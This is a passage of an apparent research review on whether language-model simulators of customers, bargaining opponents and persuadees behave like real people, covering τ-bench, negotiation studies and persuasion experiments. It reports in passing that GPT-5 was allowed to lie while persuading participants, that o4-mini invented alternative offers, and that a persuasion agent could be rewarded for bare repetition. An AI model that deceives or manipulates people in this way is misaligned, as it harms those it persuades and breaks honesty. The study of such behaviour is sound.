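The best simulator scored 76.0 on the User-Sim Index, compared with 92.7 for humans. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. The index tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's GPT models. When Zhou and colleagues paired five of the simulators with a different agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ranking hardly changed. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's style score rose from 51.6 to 71.6, so a simulated customer's writing style evidently depends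 a good deal on the agent it is talking to.

### Is it "easy mode"?

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in "easy mode" by volunteering information, tolerating its mistakes and never showing real frustration.

The agent clearly did better, but the study can't show that cooperative behaviour was the reason, because it didn't vary one behaviour at a time. If cooperativeness were the main cause, simulators that behave more like people should also give success rates closer to people's, but two models don't fit that pattern. GPT-5.1 was closer to people than GPT-4o in style (47.3 against 31.5) and in reactions to errors (88.1 against 72.4), yet its outcome calibration error was much larger (0.172 against 0.096).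 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a very poor style score but a very low outcome error.

A more mundane explanation is that language models follow written instructions better than people do. A participant has to read about someone else's wishes, keep them in mind and copy out the right details. When Seshadri and colleagues examined failed τ-bench conversations, they blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Real customers would not make some of those errors, because they know what they want. The 63.6% could therefore be lower than an agent would achieve with real customers making the same requests. But real customers are probably also less patient than paid participants, which would lower the agent's score.

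The agent did worse with all four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction following rather than greater realism, and the simulators' low index scores (46.9 to 67.2) support this explanation. But if a simulator that follows its instructions poorly lowers the agent's success rate, a human participant who does the same will lower it too.

The word counts are inconclusive because they include turns that don't follow an agent's error. Zhou and colleagues detect a change of approach from phrases such as "instead" and "let's try", but the change may not be a reaction to the agent. Many τ-bench instructions specify what the customer should ask for if the first choice is unavailable. A simulator that asks for the second choice could be counted as giving way when it is only following its instructions.

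"Easy mode" fairly describes the average result with general-purpose simulators on τ-bench, although Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers understated the agent's success on the hardest tasks. It's much less clear how much of the agent's advantage comes from the simulators' politeness and how much from their accuracy in playing the part.

### Generous raters and contented customers

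Zhou and colleagues compared the survey ratings that people and language models gave the agent. They looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings matched people's about as well as the average model's did.

GPT-5.1 rated the experience much more generously than people did. Its average rating for whether the agent felt human-like was 1.11 steps higher on a three-point scale, which is more than half the scale's range. Its average for whether the customer would use the agent again was 0.83 higher on a five-point scale, and its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task, rating this 0.15 lower. Easier conversations can't explain these differences, because GPT-5.1 and the people rated the same ones. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would be rewarding the agent for a natural manner that people hadn't noticed.

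People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They judged 70.6% of the runs that failed it to be successes, and 33% of the runs that passed it to be failures or only partial successes. They were therefore about as likely to call a run a success whether it had passed or failed the check.

Company policy accounts for some of this. The check gives full marks to an agent that refuses a forbidden request, but the customer leaves without getting what they asked for. Of the conversations that customers said had ended in such a refusal, 81% passed. The check also fails reasonable solutions other than the expected one, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks. Customers can also be wrong, because they have little reason to study the company's rules and may not notice a wrong entry in its database.

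We should expect this kind of disagreement when the customer is also a counterparty. An agent that gives a traveller a $100 certificate against the airline's rules pleases the traveller but fails the airline, its principal. Replacing the automatic check with the verdict of a real or simulated customer would leave out the principal's interests.

### Do the same habits appear elsewhere?

Simulated users are also more cooperative than real ones in most other settings, and wordier in some. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest differences. In 2,124 conversations, 146 people asked an AI assistant for help planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a way to learn a skill, and in another 1,856, simulated users did the same. The simulated users wrote 178 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, compared with 37 for people. They were polite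 in 99.8% of conversations, compared with 4.7% for people, and gave purely positive feedback in 99.6%, compared with 25%. They promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6% of conversations, compared with 13.6% for people, and rated its practicality 1.997 out of 2, compared with 1.57.

The comparison is imperfect because the simulated users always talked to GPT models, while people talked to a mixture of assistants whose replies were more than twice as long. Still, the different assistants are unlikely to explain a politeness gap as large as 5% versus nearly 100%.

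On τ-bench's retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers were polite in 39.2% of turns, against 19.9% for people, but were hardly any wordier, averaging 13.4 words per turn against about 12.5 for Americans. The similar averages are compatible with the gap in very short turns that Zhou and colleagues found, because people who alternate between two-word answers and long explanations can have the same average as a simulator that always writes one medium-length sentence.

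The results for shopping are mixed too. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a persona based on each person and had it repeat the tasks. These simulated twins wrote shorter opening messages than the people did (7.8 tokens against 14.8) but more text over the whole session (218 characters against 120). The twins rarely mentioned frustration in their written comments, while people complained of being shown clothes for the wrong sex or too few options. Yet the twins reported less satisfaction with the product they chose (3.97 out of 5 against 4.5). On most other survey questions the two groups didn't differ significantly.

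In chats with general-purpose assistants, the pattern is closer to the one on τ-bench. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users disclose more about themselves than real users do and are more easily satisfied. *PRISM-X* (2026) rates how much users agree with the assistant and validate what it says, on a scale from 1 to 10. Simulated users averaged 3.41 and people 1.18, with 90% of people scoring 1. Fine-tuning helps with some of these habits. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* reports that UserLM-2.0, a newer specialised simulator, front-loads and repeats information less than the other simulators tested but is still much wordier than real users.

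Complaints are harder to compare because the result depends on how one counts them. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests AI models with simulated users in virtual worlds, finds frustration or hostility in 3.2% of human utterances and 0.1% of simulated ones. The human figure comes from only 154 utterances, so it represents about five outbursts. The simulated users also spoke about 40 times as often. Per 100 time steps, people expressed frustration roughly 0.012 times and simulated users 0.016 times, which is about the same. The lower percentage for simulated users therefore mostly reflects how much more they said.

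Much of this evidence comes from paid participants, who have little at stake, but two studies of real customers suggest that the cooperative bias isn't just a product of role-playing. Chen sampled messages from customers of the matchmaking service who never went on to buy. A language model classed 25.1% of these messages as resistance to the sales agent, compared with 13.5% of the messages a simulator wrote at the same points in the same conversations. Customers seemed to be weighing up a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. At a point where one real customer wrote "Busy", the simulator asked how much the service cost.

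The other study, *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used three months of records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, including their conversations with customer service. It tested how well language models could predict what each user would do or say next. The models were unrealistically positive and polite, and they struggled to imitate dissatisfied customers. The true gap between simulated and real customers may be larger, because the researchers removed interactions that a model had flagged as harmful, such as hate speech. This probably excluded some of the angriest customers.

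### Newer models that argue back

Most of the simulators in these studies are from 2025 or earlier, and some newer models are less cooperative than real people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, published in November 2026, takes WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said, and has a simulator write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also pushed back more than people did, with Sonnet doing so after half of the challenges. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest of the five models, pushed back less than people did.

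So these models aren't too agreeable, but they object to the assistant's mistakes more often than people do. When a judge model considered the assistant's challenge correct, GPT-6 Luna disputed it 21.1% of the time, close to the 19.3% for people. When the judge considered the challenge mistaken, Luna disputed it 48.8% of the time and people 23.8%. Luna even objected when the assistant agreed with a false claim that Luna's own character had just made. One real user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and repeated the argument after the assistant agreed. Luna, playing that user, explained why the argument was wrong.

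These were chatbot users rather than customers, and the judge came from the same family of models as Luna, so the two may tend to treat the same answers as correct. The conversations were also chosen because the challenges in them were unusually explicit. In a random sample of challenges, real users pushed back only 8–10% of the time. Still, the result suggests that a simulator can object often and be unrealistic. The nurse in the car sale knows little about engines and might accept a false claim about the timing belt, while a simulator that plays her using all of its own knowledge might not.

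## Do simulated opponents bargain as people do?

Language models usually reach a deal when they bargain, and in one comparison with human results they were more inclined than people to reach one. But they don't reliably concede more on price. Some give away most of the gains from a trade, while others keep most of them, and a different prompt can change the same model's price considerably.

The politeness of simulated customers is a poor guide to how simulated opponents bargain, because a buyer and a seller want opposite things on price. Many of the models in the experiments below were told to get a good deal, not to imitate a person, so the results mainly show how models bargain by default.

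### A house sale

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared people and language models in the sale of a house. Both sides see the $240,000 asking price, a description of the house and the prices of similar houses nearby. Each side also has a private reservation price, the worst price it would accept, which is $225,000 for the seller and $235,000 for the buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so this $10,000 range is the zone of possible agreement. If the house sells for $233,000, the seller gets $8,000 of the gain, or surplus, and the buyer gets $2,000.

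An anchor is an early figure that pulls later offers towards it, such as an opening bid of $215,000. A concession is a move towards the other side's position, such as raising that bid to $222,000.

The human negotiations come from a data set that Heddaya and colleagues published in 2023. Shah and colleagues had each of four small OpenAI models play both sides of 100 negotiations. In one format the two sides wrote freely, and in the other they exchanged only numbers.

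To describe how each side conceded, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to its offers:

offer = d + b · tanh(a · turn − c)

This is an S-shaped curve, which suits a negotiator who holds firm, gives ground and then holds firm again. Its middle is d, b is half the total movement, a sets how abruptly the movement happens, and c sets when. A rigidity index, 1 − 1.32 / (|a| · T), where T is the number of rounds, is close to 1 if the concessions come in one short burst and close to 0 if they are spread over the whole negotiation. These are the medians for the free-text format:

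| Who bargained | Price | Middle of buyer's offers | Middle of seller's offers | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,500 | $229,500 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $225,000 | $227,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $225,000 | $226,500 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $227,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $228,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

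People typically split the surplus evenly, but with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the buyer typically got all of it. Prices hardly changed when the two sides could exchange only numbers.

The table shows where each side's offers were centred, and people and models differ there. Shah and colleagues treat this centre, the middle of the curve, as the anchor, and conclude that people open near the midpoint of the zone while model buyers open at the seller's minimum. But it can't be the opening offer, because the human buyers' figure is higher than the human sellers', and a buyer who opened above the seller's price would have nothing to negotiate.

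The model buyers' figure of $225,000 may also simply reflect their instructions. The buyer prompts in the paper's appendix give $225,000 as the target price, though these prompts belong to a later experiment and the main experiment may have used different wording. One likely reason the sellers gave in is that those played by GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. A buyer who knows that the seller will take $225,000 has little reason to offer more.

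Only GPT-4o-mini was more rigid than people. As a seller, it scored 0.74 on the rigidity index against 0.72 for people in free text, a negligible difference, and 0.71 against 0.65 with numbers only. It still typically sold at the minimum price. The index measures the timing of concessions, not their size, so it is a poor measure of toughness. As a buyer, GPT-4.1-mini showed almost no rigidity, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a sign of over-compliance, yet it typically paid the lowest price the seller could accept.

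The models also differed from people in their tactics. Listening and asking about the other side's needs made up 30% of people's strategies and less than 5% of any model's. o4-mini relied heavily on building rapport, but it also invented alternative offers 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. It could evidently play the nurse in the car sale, who might bluff about a cheaper car seen yesterday, but it would perhaps bluff too often. Another language model labeled the strategies, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, so the small percentages are rough.

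In the later experiment, Shah and colleagues varied which side had the stronger position. A strong seller, for example, had plenty of interest from buyers and no hurry, while a weak buyer had a growing family and no other house in view. GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in five of them. GPT-4.1-mini's ranged from $230,000 to $233,800, but fell to $225,000 in every scenario when the researchers removed the description of the house and the local sales from the prompt. Shah and colleagues conclude that people adapt to their bargaining position and these models don't. The experiment supports their claim about the models, but it doesn't test whether people adapt, because the human data cover only the original scenario.

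### Similar totals, different offers

In the house sale, a model's price depends on how it plays both sides. A trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly what each player is willing to give up.

Three players each start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or decline. The 216 human participants, all in the United States, each played two games and kept their gains from one as a bonus. Qian and colleagues then gave language models the same starting positions and told them to make as much money as possible.

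With three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and groups of GPT-4o players achieved 62%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But when another player accepted their offer, people gained $1.21 on average and gave about one chip for each chip they received, while GPT-4o gained $0.44 and gave nearly 1.8. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted these generous offers, whereas people made more demanding offers and were rejected more often. The total gain doesn't show this difference, because what one player gives away another player gains.

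Some of the generosity may come from bad arithmetic. In the two-colour game, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of $0.31 on its accepted proposals, although it was prompted to propose only profitable trades. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Qian and colleagues also never put people and models in the same group, so the study can't show how a person would have exploited GPT-4o's generosity, or whether GPT-4o would have become less generous in response.

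### Are models too ready to close?

In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu had language models negotiate supply contracts, in which a supplier and a retailer agree on a wholesale price and an order quantity before they know how much customers will buy. The models worked in eight groups of three suppliers and three retailers, according to *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, an article on the website of the warehousing company Mecalux. The researchers compared the models with people in an earlier experiment by Davis and Hyndman. According to Liang and Xu's summary in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the models were more inclined to agree than people were, which raised efficiency but may have made the split less equal.

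In Liang and Xu's own experiment, nine models negotiated similar contracts with one another 9,840 times and reached agreement 98.9% of the time. People in Davis and Hyndman's experiment also agreed at a high rate, so that figure alone doesn't show that the models were too eager. But a party that signs a contract at a loss is too eager by any standard. The weakest models signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest.

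Models also sometimes fail to reach a deal. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) tested different buyers against the same simulated seller, Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in 98% of negotiations and the larger GPT-4o in 76%. Deals were also generally more common between models from the same family, so a developer who uses one family for both the agent and the simulated counterparty may see more deals than a mixed pair would reach.

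One of the transcripts from Oh and colleagues contains a move that a human seller would probably reject. GPT-4o-mini wanted a bicycle that Gemini 1.5 Pro was selling for $450. It offered $350, and the seller came down to $375. A human buyer would normally then offer something in between, but GPT-4o-mini lowered its offer to $340, and the negotiation still ended in a deal. The researchers comment that moves like this would stall with a human seller, though they didn't test it with one. A seller who had just made a concession might take offence.

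The buyer's private reasoning suggests that it went back on its offer by mistake, not as a tactic. The buyer describes $375 as above its maximum budget, although its limit for a bicycle in this benchmark is $400. The seller's behaviour matters more for simulation, because if a simulated seller tolerates a buyer who goes back on an offer, an agent that practises against it has no reason to avoid doing the same.

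### Bargaining with a known AI

Economic games reduce bargaining to a few moves. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Shah and colleagues report that Ross, Kim and Lo tested language models on classic games from behavioural economics in 2024 and found them more altruistic and less loss-averse than people. Newer models differ substantially between families, according to a comparison of 25 models by Affonso cited in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026). Neither finding shows how today's models compare with people in the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means risking exploitation.

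Fu and colleagues' own experiment raises the separate problem that people may bargain differently once they know they are dealing with an AI. Pairs of players took turns proposing how to divide 100 points, for up to three rounds, and the points lost value with each delay. Some participants faced another person and others faced a GPT-based agent. For some of those facing the agent, its earnings could go to another participant.

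People offered more to a human opponent than to the AI. They were about as willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI as from a person, but they accepted the AI's unfair offers more often when another person might benefit from its earnings. They reached agreement no sooner with people than with the AI.

The nurse in the car sale would be bargaining with an AI that works for a human owner, so transcripts of people haggling with each other are an imperfect standard for judging a simulated nurse. A real nurse might make the AI a lower offer than she would make the owner in person. She might also be more forgiving of a poor offer if she thinks about the owner who will receive the money.

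Results with human and artificial players can also depend on how the two sides communicate. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated with language-model suppliers. The outcomes mostly resembled those between people. But when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the models obtained higher wholesale prices, which suggests they were not too agreeable in that setting.

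### Tactics in Diplomacy

Price negotiations leave little room for alliances or broken promises, but both are common in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory in Europe. They exchange private messages and then submit their moves at the same time, and they are free to break any promise they made.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared the tactics in messages written by people and by three language models. They looked for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring, and expressing personal thoughts. The models received situations from 1,000 points in real online games and replied to the other player's last message. Another language model marked which tactics each message contained.

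Li and colleagues scored each tactic 1 if it was present and 0 if it wasn't, divided by the number of sentences, and averaged the results. This gave people and each of the three models a profile of eight numbers, and the distance between two profiles measured how different their tactics were. Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, came closest to people. A smaller model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest away, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. If "agreeable" means having a warm, supportive tone, these models weren't uniformly more agreeable than human players.

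Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 human messages, which moved their tactics modestly closer to people's. The improvement was clearest for rapport, compliments and apologies, while reassurance and personal thoughts remained difficult. The model that had been furthest from people changed most, with a reported improvement of 2.2% in cosine distance, compared with 0.7% for Magistral.

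Message length may account for some of these differences. Because each tactic counts at most once per message, a compliment adds 0.5 to the score of a two-sentence message but only 0.1 to that of a ten-sentence one. A model that writes long replies will look less complimentary than people even if it gives as many compliments, and fine-tuning could narrow the gap just by changing reply length.

The fine-tuning data also came only from phases in which the player went on to gain territory. That suits a developer who wants a strong negotiator, but a simulator should also reproduce people who bargain badly. Li and colleagues didn't have the fine-tuned models play full games, so the study doesn't show whether the models keep promises, betray allies or recognise betrayal as people do. Matching people's tactics isn't enough to show this, because a message counts as reassurance whether the player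 means it or is about to attack.

### Price, readiness to close and tone

These models are more agreeable in how readily they close deals than in the prices they accept. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models as negotiators, and all but GPT-4o-mini closed between 93.4% and 99.9% of the deals that were possible. Among the models that closed at least 97%, the share of the available surplus they captured ranged from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which closed the most deals, to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's result shows that a model can close nearly every deal without giving away as much as Doubao did.

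Opening offers and concessions vary as much from model to model. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 opened as a seller at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It still closed a high share of deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a buyer, gave up 67% of the remaining surplus in each round and ended with only 24% of the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a seller, gave up 43% per round and ended with 73%, but it closed the fewest deals of any seller. A developer could therefore get an opponent that concedes easily or one that bargains hard from the same company.

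Liang and Xu found similar differences between companies' models. When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Each side's costs of delay, which were stated in the prompt, mattered even more. They accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's settings explained. Limiting GPT-5-mini to sending only numbers also raised the buyer's share from 42% to 51%.

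A single result from a simulated opponent is therefore weak evidence of how people would bargain. If an agent sells cars at a good price to a simulated nurse, the price may depend more on a line in the prompt about how urgently she needs a car than on the agent's skill. None of these three studies has human players, so they show how much models differ from one another but not which model or prompt comes closest to how people bargain.

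Developers can also assign agreeableness directly. In the competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), entrants wrote prompts for AI negotiators that bargained with one another. Shah and colleagues report that warm negotiators reached agreement more often. Walsh, who summarised the competition for the MIT Sloan School of Management, writes that aggressive ones sometimes secured strong terms but were more likely to end in deadlock. Tone can therefore affect whether a deal happens, at least between models.

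Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting warmth and dominance separately, each on a scale such as 0 to 100, so that a negotiator can be friendly and still press hard for its own interests. They describe the evidence as mixed on whether people respond to an AI's warmth and dominance as they would to a person's. They also warn that equal steps on the scale may not produce equal changes in behaviour, and that the same setting may work differently in another model.

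Vaccaro and Curhan consider AI negotiators useful for research partly because they can stay warm when the other side is hostile, whereas people's conduct varies with their opponent's behaviour, fatigue and emotion. This steadiness is a flaw in a simulator, since a simulated nurse with her warmth set to 70 might stay friendly even with an evasive seller.

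## Are simulated people easier to persuade and deceive?

Simulated people are not generally easier to persuade than real people. Some models accept most of the arguments they are given, others reject arguments that changed real people's minds, and one model swung between these extremes when researchers reworded its prompt. Simulators seem to be swayed by the wrong things, such as bare repetition. Models and people are similarly bad at telling lies from truths, but how readily a model believes a statement depends heavily on its instructions.

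Suppose the agent selling the hatchback tells the nurse that its high mileage is nothing to worry about. We can ask how far her opinion moves, whether it moves for reasons that would sway a real buyer, such as evidence of gentle motorway driving, and whether she notices if the agent has lied about the mileage. These questions are easy to confuse, but a simulator can get one right and the others wrong.

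### How people change their minds during a conversation

Most persuasion experiments measure people's beliefs only before and after a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes PersuasionTrace, a platform that also measures them during the conversation. A participant rates their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argues for the other side, usually over four turns, and the participant rates the claim again after each of its messages. GPT-5's instructions allow it to lie.

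Moore and colleagues analysed 255 conversations with people in the United States. GPT-5 changed people's minds whether they typed or spoke, and whether they discussed a standard claim or a decision in their own lives. In each case, beliefs changed more than in control conversations about an unrelated topic, though the control group had only nine people.

Moore and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to look for typical patterns of change in 84 conversations about the social-media claim. The algorithm put 44 people in a group that barely moved (0.039 on average, where 1 is the full length of the scale) and 40 in a group that moved by 0.437. The second group shifted sharply early on, then drifted part of the way back and settled. Similarly, a nurse who writes "fair enough" after the seller's second message might have doubts again by the fourth.

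The algorithm was set to find two groups, so it would have found two in any data, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the split mostly reflects how far people moved. Asking people for their opinion after every message may also make them less likely to change it. Still, the average movement across all 84 people, about 0.23, is typical of neither group, so a simulator that always moved by that amount would match the average but behave like very few of the people.

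### When the persuader only repeats the claim

To test whether simulated persuadees respond to the quality of an argument, Moore and colleagues paired them with a persuader that gave no arguments. In each of its four turns, its message was one sentence stating that the claim was true, or false if that was its side. The researchers compared how far beliefs moved in response to these statements and to GPT-5's arguments, using the same 27 claims and starting beliefs.

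A plainly prompted model moved 0.076 more under repetition than under argument. In one conversation about government censorship of the internet, its belief started at 0.027 and rose to only 0.030 in response to GPT-5's arguments, but to 0.92 under repetition. The measure of movement counts both directions, so a simulator that moved equally far away from the persuader's side would score just as high. However, the repeating persuader also did well when Moore and colleagues counted only movement towards its own side, so much of the effect was probably persuasion.

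No people took part in this test. Moore and colleagues assume that restating a claim isn't persuasive, but repetition does affect people a little. Statements seem truer to people who have met them before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested this effect with 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Both groups rated the truth of statements such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", some of which they had already rated for another quality, such as how interesting they were. Having seen a statement before raised people's truth ratings by 0.26 on a six-point scale and GPT-3's by 0.54. The effect on GPT-3 was very roughly twice as large, but the margins of error overlap.

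A rise of 0.26 is about 5% of that scale, whereas GPT-5's arguments moved people by about 23% of the scale used to measure their effect. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different kinds of claims, and Griffin and colleagues exposed people to each statement only once before the test. But it suggests that argument should move a realistic simulated person much more than repetition does, and that repetition should still have a small effect. Repetition moved the plain simulator more than argument did.

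Griffin and colleagues also found that GPT-3 overreacted in both directions. They repeated an earlier study in which 7,286 people in 15 countries read a news article about falling purchasing power. Blaming politicians made the article slightly more convincing to people (by 0.08 on a seven-point scale) and much more convincing to GPT-3 (by 0.48). Blaming immigrants made it less convincing to both, by 0.12 for people and 0.93 for GPT-3. Gullibility alone wouldn't explain GPT-3's response to the anti-immigrant version. Both kinds of blame also did more to make people want to act if they felt they had received less than they deserved, but GPT-3's simulated readers showed no such difference.

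### A persuadee with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues built an alternative that represents the persuadee's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a set of statements linked by probabilities. When belief in one statement changes, so does belief in the statements linked to it. For the claim about social media, one linked statement might be that short videos reduce attention span. A language model proposes four such statements for each claim and draws the links, and another model supplies the probabilities. The researchers then remove statements that have no path to the claim.

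The simulator takes three steps each time the persuader writes:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It notes which beliefs each argument bears on, how relevant it is, which side it supports, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility.
2. A program updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes the persuadee's reply, using the updated beliefs and the conversation so far.

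The second step calculates a force for each argument, f = (φ/3) · r, where r is the argument's relevance to a belief, from 0 to 1, and φ is the strength of its rhetoric, weighted by what this persuadee responds to. (Each simulated persuadee responds to only one of logic, emotion and credibility, which simplifies how real people respond.) The argument's direction is u = 2(p − 0.5), where p runs from 0 for an argument wholly against the persuader's side to 1 for one wholly in favour. If u is positive, the program multiplies the weight of the belief being true by 1 + f · u. If u is negative, it divides that weight by 1 + f · |u|. It then rescales the probabilities so they add to 1.

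Suppose a persuader arguing for the social-media claim cites a study of attention spans, with f = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Then u is 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.4. A persuadee who gave the statement about attention spans a probability of 50% now gives it 1.4 / (1.4 + 1), or about 58%. The links then carry part of that change to the social-media claim.

| | Plain model | Model told about the network | Belief-network target | People |
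|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra movement under repetition | +0.076 | +0.098 | −0.069 | – |
| Difference between arguing for and against | 0.154 | 0.236 | 0.077 | – |
| Human-likeness, out of 100 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| Replay error (lower is better) | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1429 | 0.1507 |

Repetition shifted the belief-network target's views less than argument did. An ordinary model with the network described in its prompt didn't show this difference, so the explicit updating evidently matters. But the result follows largely from the design, since a bare assertion contains little logic, emotion or claim to expertise and so should have almost no force. The test confirms that the mechanism works as intended, but doesn't show that people would react the same way.

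The second row of the table measures whether a simulator is easier to persuade of one side than the other. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, the model told about the network went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued in favour. It stayed at 0.99 when it started there and GPT-5 argued against. Moore and colleagues treat a smaller difference as better, but real people may also find some claims easier to accept than to give up, and a faithful simulator would be as biased as they are.

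The human-likeness scores are weak evidence because they come from a model, GPT-5.4, which read 50 conversations of each kind along with the belief ratings. The ConvApparel study found that a model judge can agree well with outside observers and still misjudge what participants felt. Here, the belief-network target scored slightly higher than real people, so the judge was evidently rating how well each persuadee fitted its own idea of a person.

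Replay error compares beliefs directly. Moore and colleagues started each simulator with the beliefs of a real participant in the social-media conversations, then measured how far its final beliefs were from those of a person who had started in a similar position, both on the claim and on the linked beliefs. The three simulators were almost tied, and all came slightly closer than another real person with similar starting beliefs did. People's reactions vary so much that a simulator can score well by staying near the middle. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result, but this comparison comes closest to the real question, and the belief-network target has hardly any advantage in it.

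### Which persuader looks best?

The choice of target can change which persuader seems strongest. Moore and colleagues tested the repeating persuader alongside GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 405 conversations for each pairing of persuader and target. The repeating persuader ranked second of the six against the plain model and first against the model told about the network, but last against the belief-network target. Gemini also looked much less persuasive against the belief-network target than against the others. A developer who trained an agent to persuade the plain model could therefore reward it for saying the same thing four times.

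Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, found that the persuadee mattered much less. They ranked 15 models with nine published tests of persuasion, seven of which use a simulated persuadee. The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25 among the eight reliable tests. But when they replaced the usual persuadee, GPT-4.1 mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in two tests, the new rankings correlated at 0.77 and 0.83 with the old ones. Repeating part of those tests with the same persuadee gave 0.85 and 0.72, so changing the persuadee made about as much difference as running the test again.

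The two studies are compatible. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared two persuadees that were both models with plain prompts, which may share the same weaknesses, and they did not instruct any persuader to simply repeat a claim. In PersuasionTrace, the large change came from a persuadee that was built differently. Replacing one chat model with another is therefore a poor check on whether a ranking of persuaders would hold for people.

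A persona may also matter more than the model that plays it. In one of the nine tests, models try to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. The test uses two personas, and the models' rankings with the two had a correlation of −0.30, so models that did well with one tended to do badly with the other. Each ranking is based on only 40 conversations per model, so some of the disagreement is probably noise.

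### Which arguments change people's minds?

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, give their reasons and invite others to argue with them. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks it with a delta. The forum therefore provides real people's verdicts on thousands of different arguments, which PersuasionTrace lacks.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same post, but only one earned a delta. The researchers told eight models to act as the poster, showed them one reply at a time, and asked whether it had changed their view.

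The models' answers agreed only slightly with the posters'. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half the replies had succeeded, these values mean the models were right about 54% to 59% of the time.

Low agreement doesn't by itself show that models are persuaded differently from people. A single post reveals little about its author. Human readers might also struggle to guess which reply would succeed, but Chen and colleagues didn't test any. The labels are imperfect too, since a poster who gave no delta at first may have been persuaded later in the discussion.

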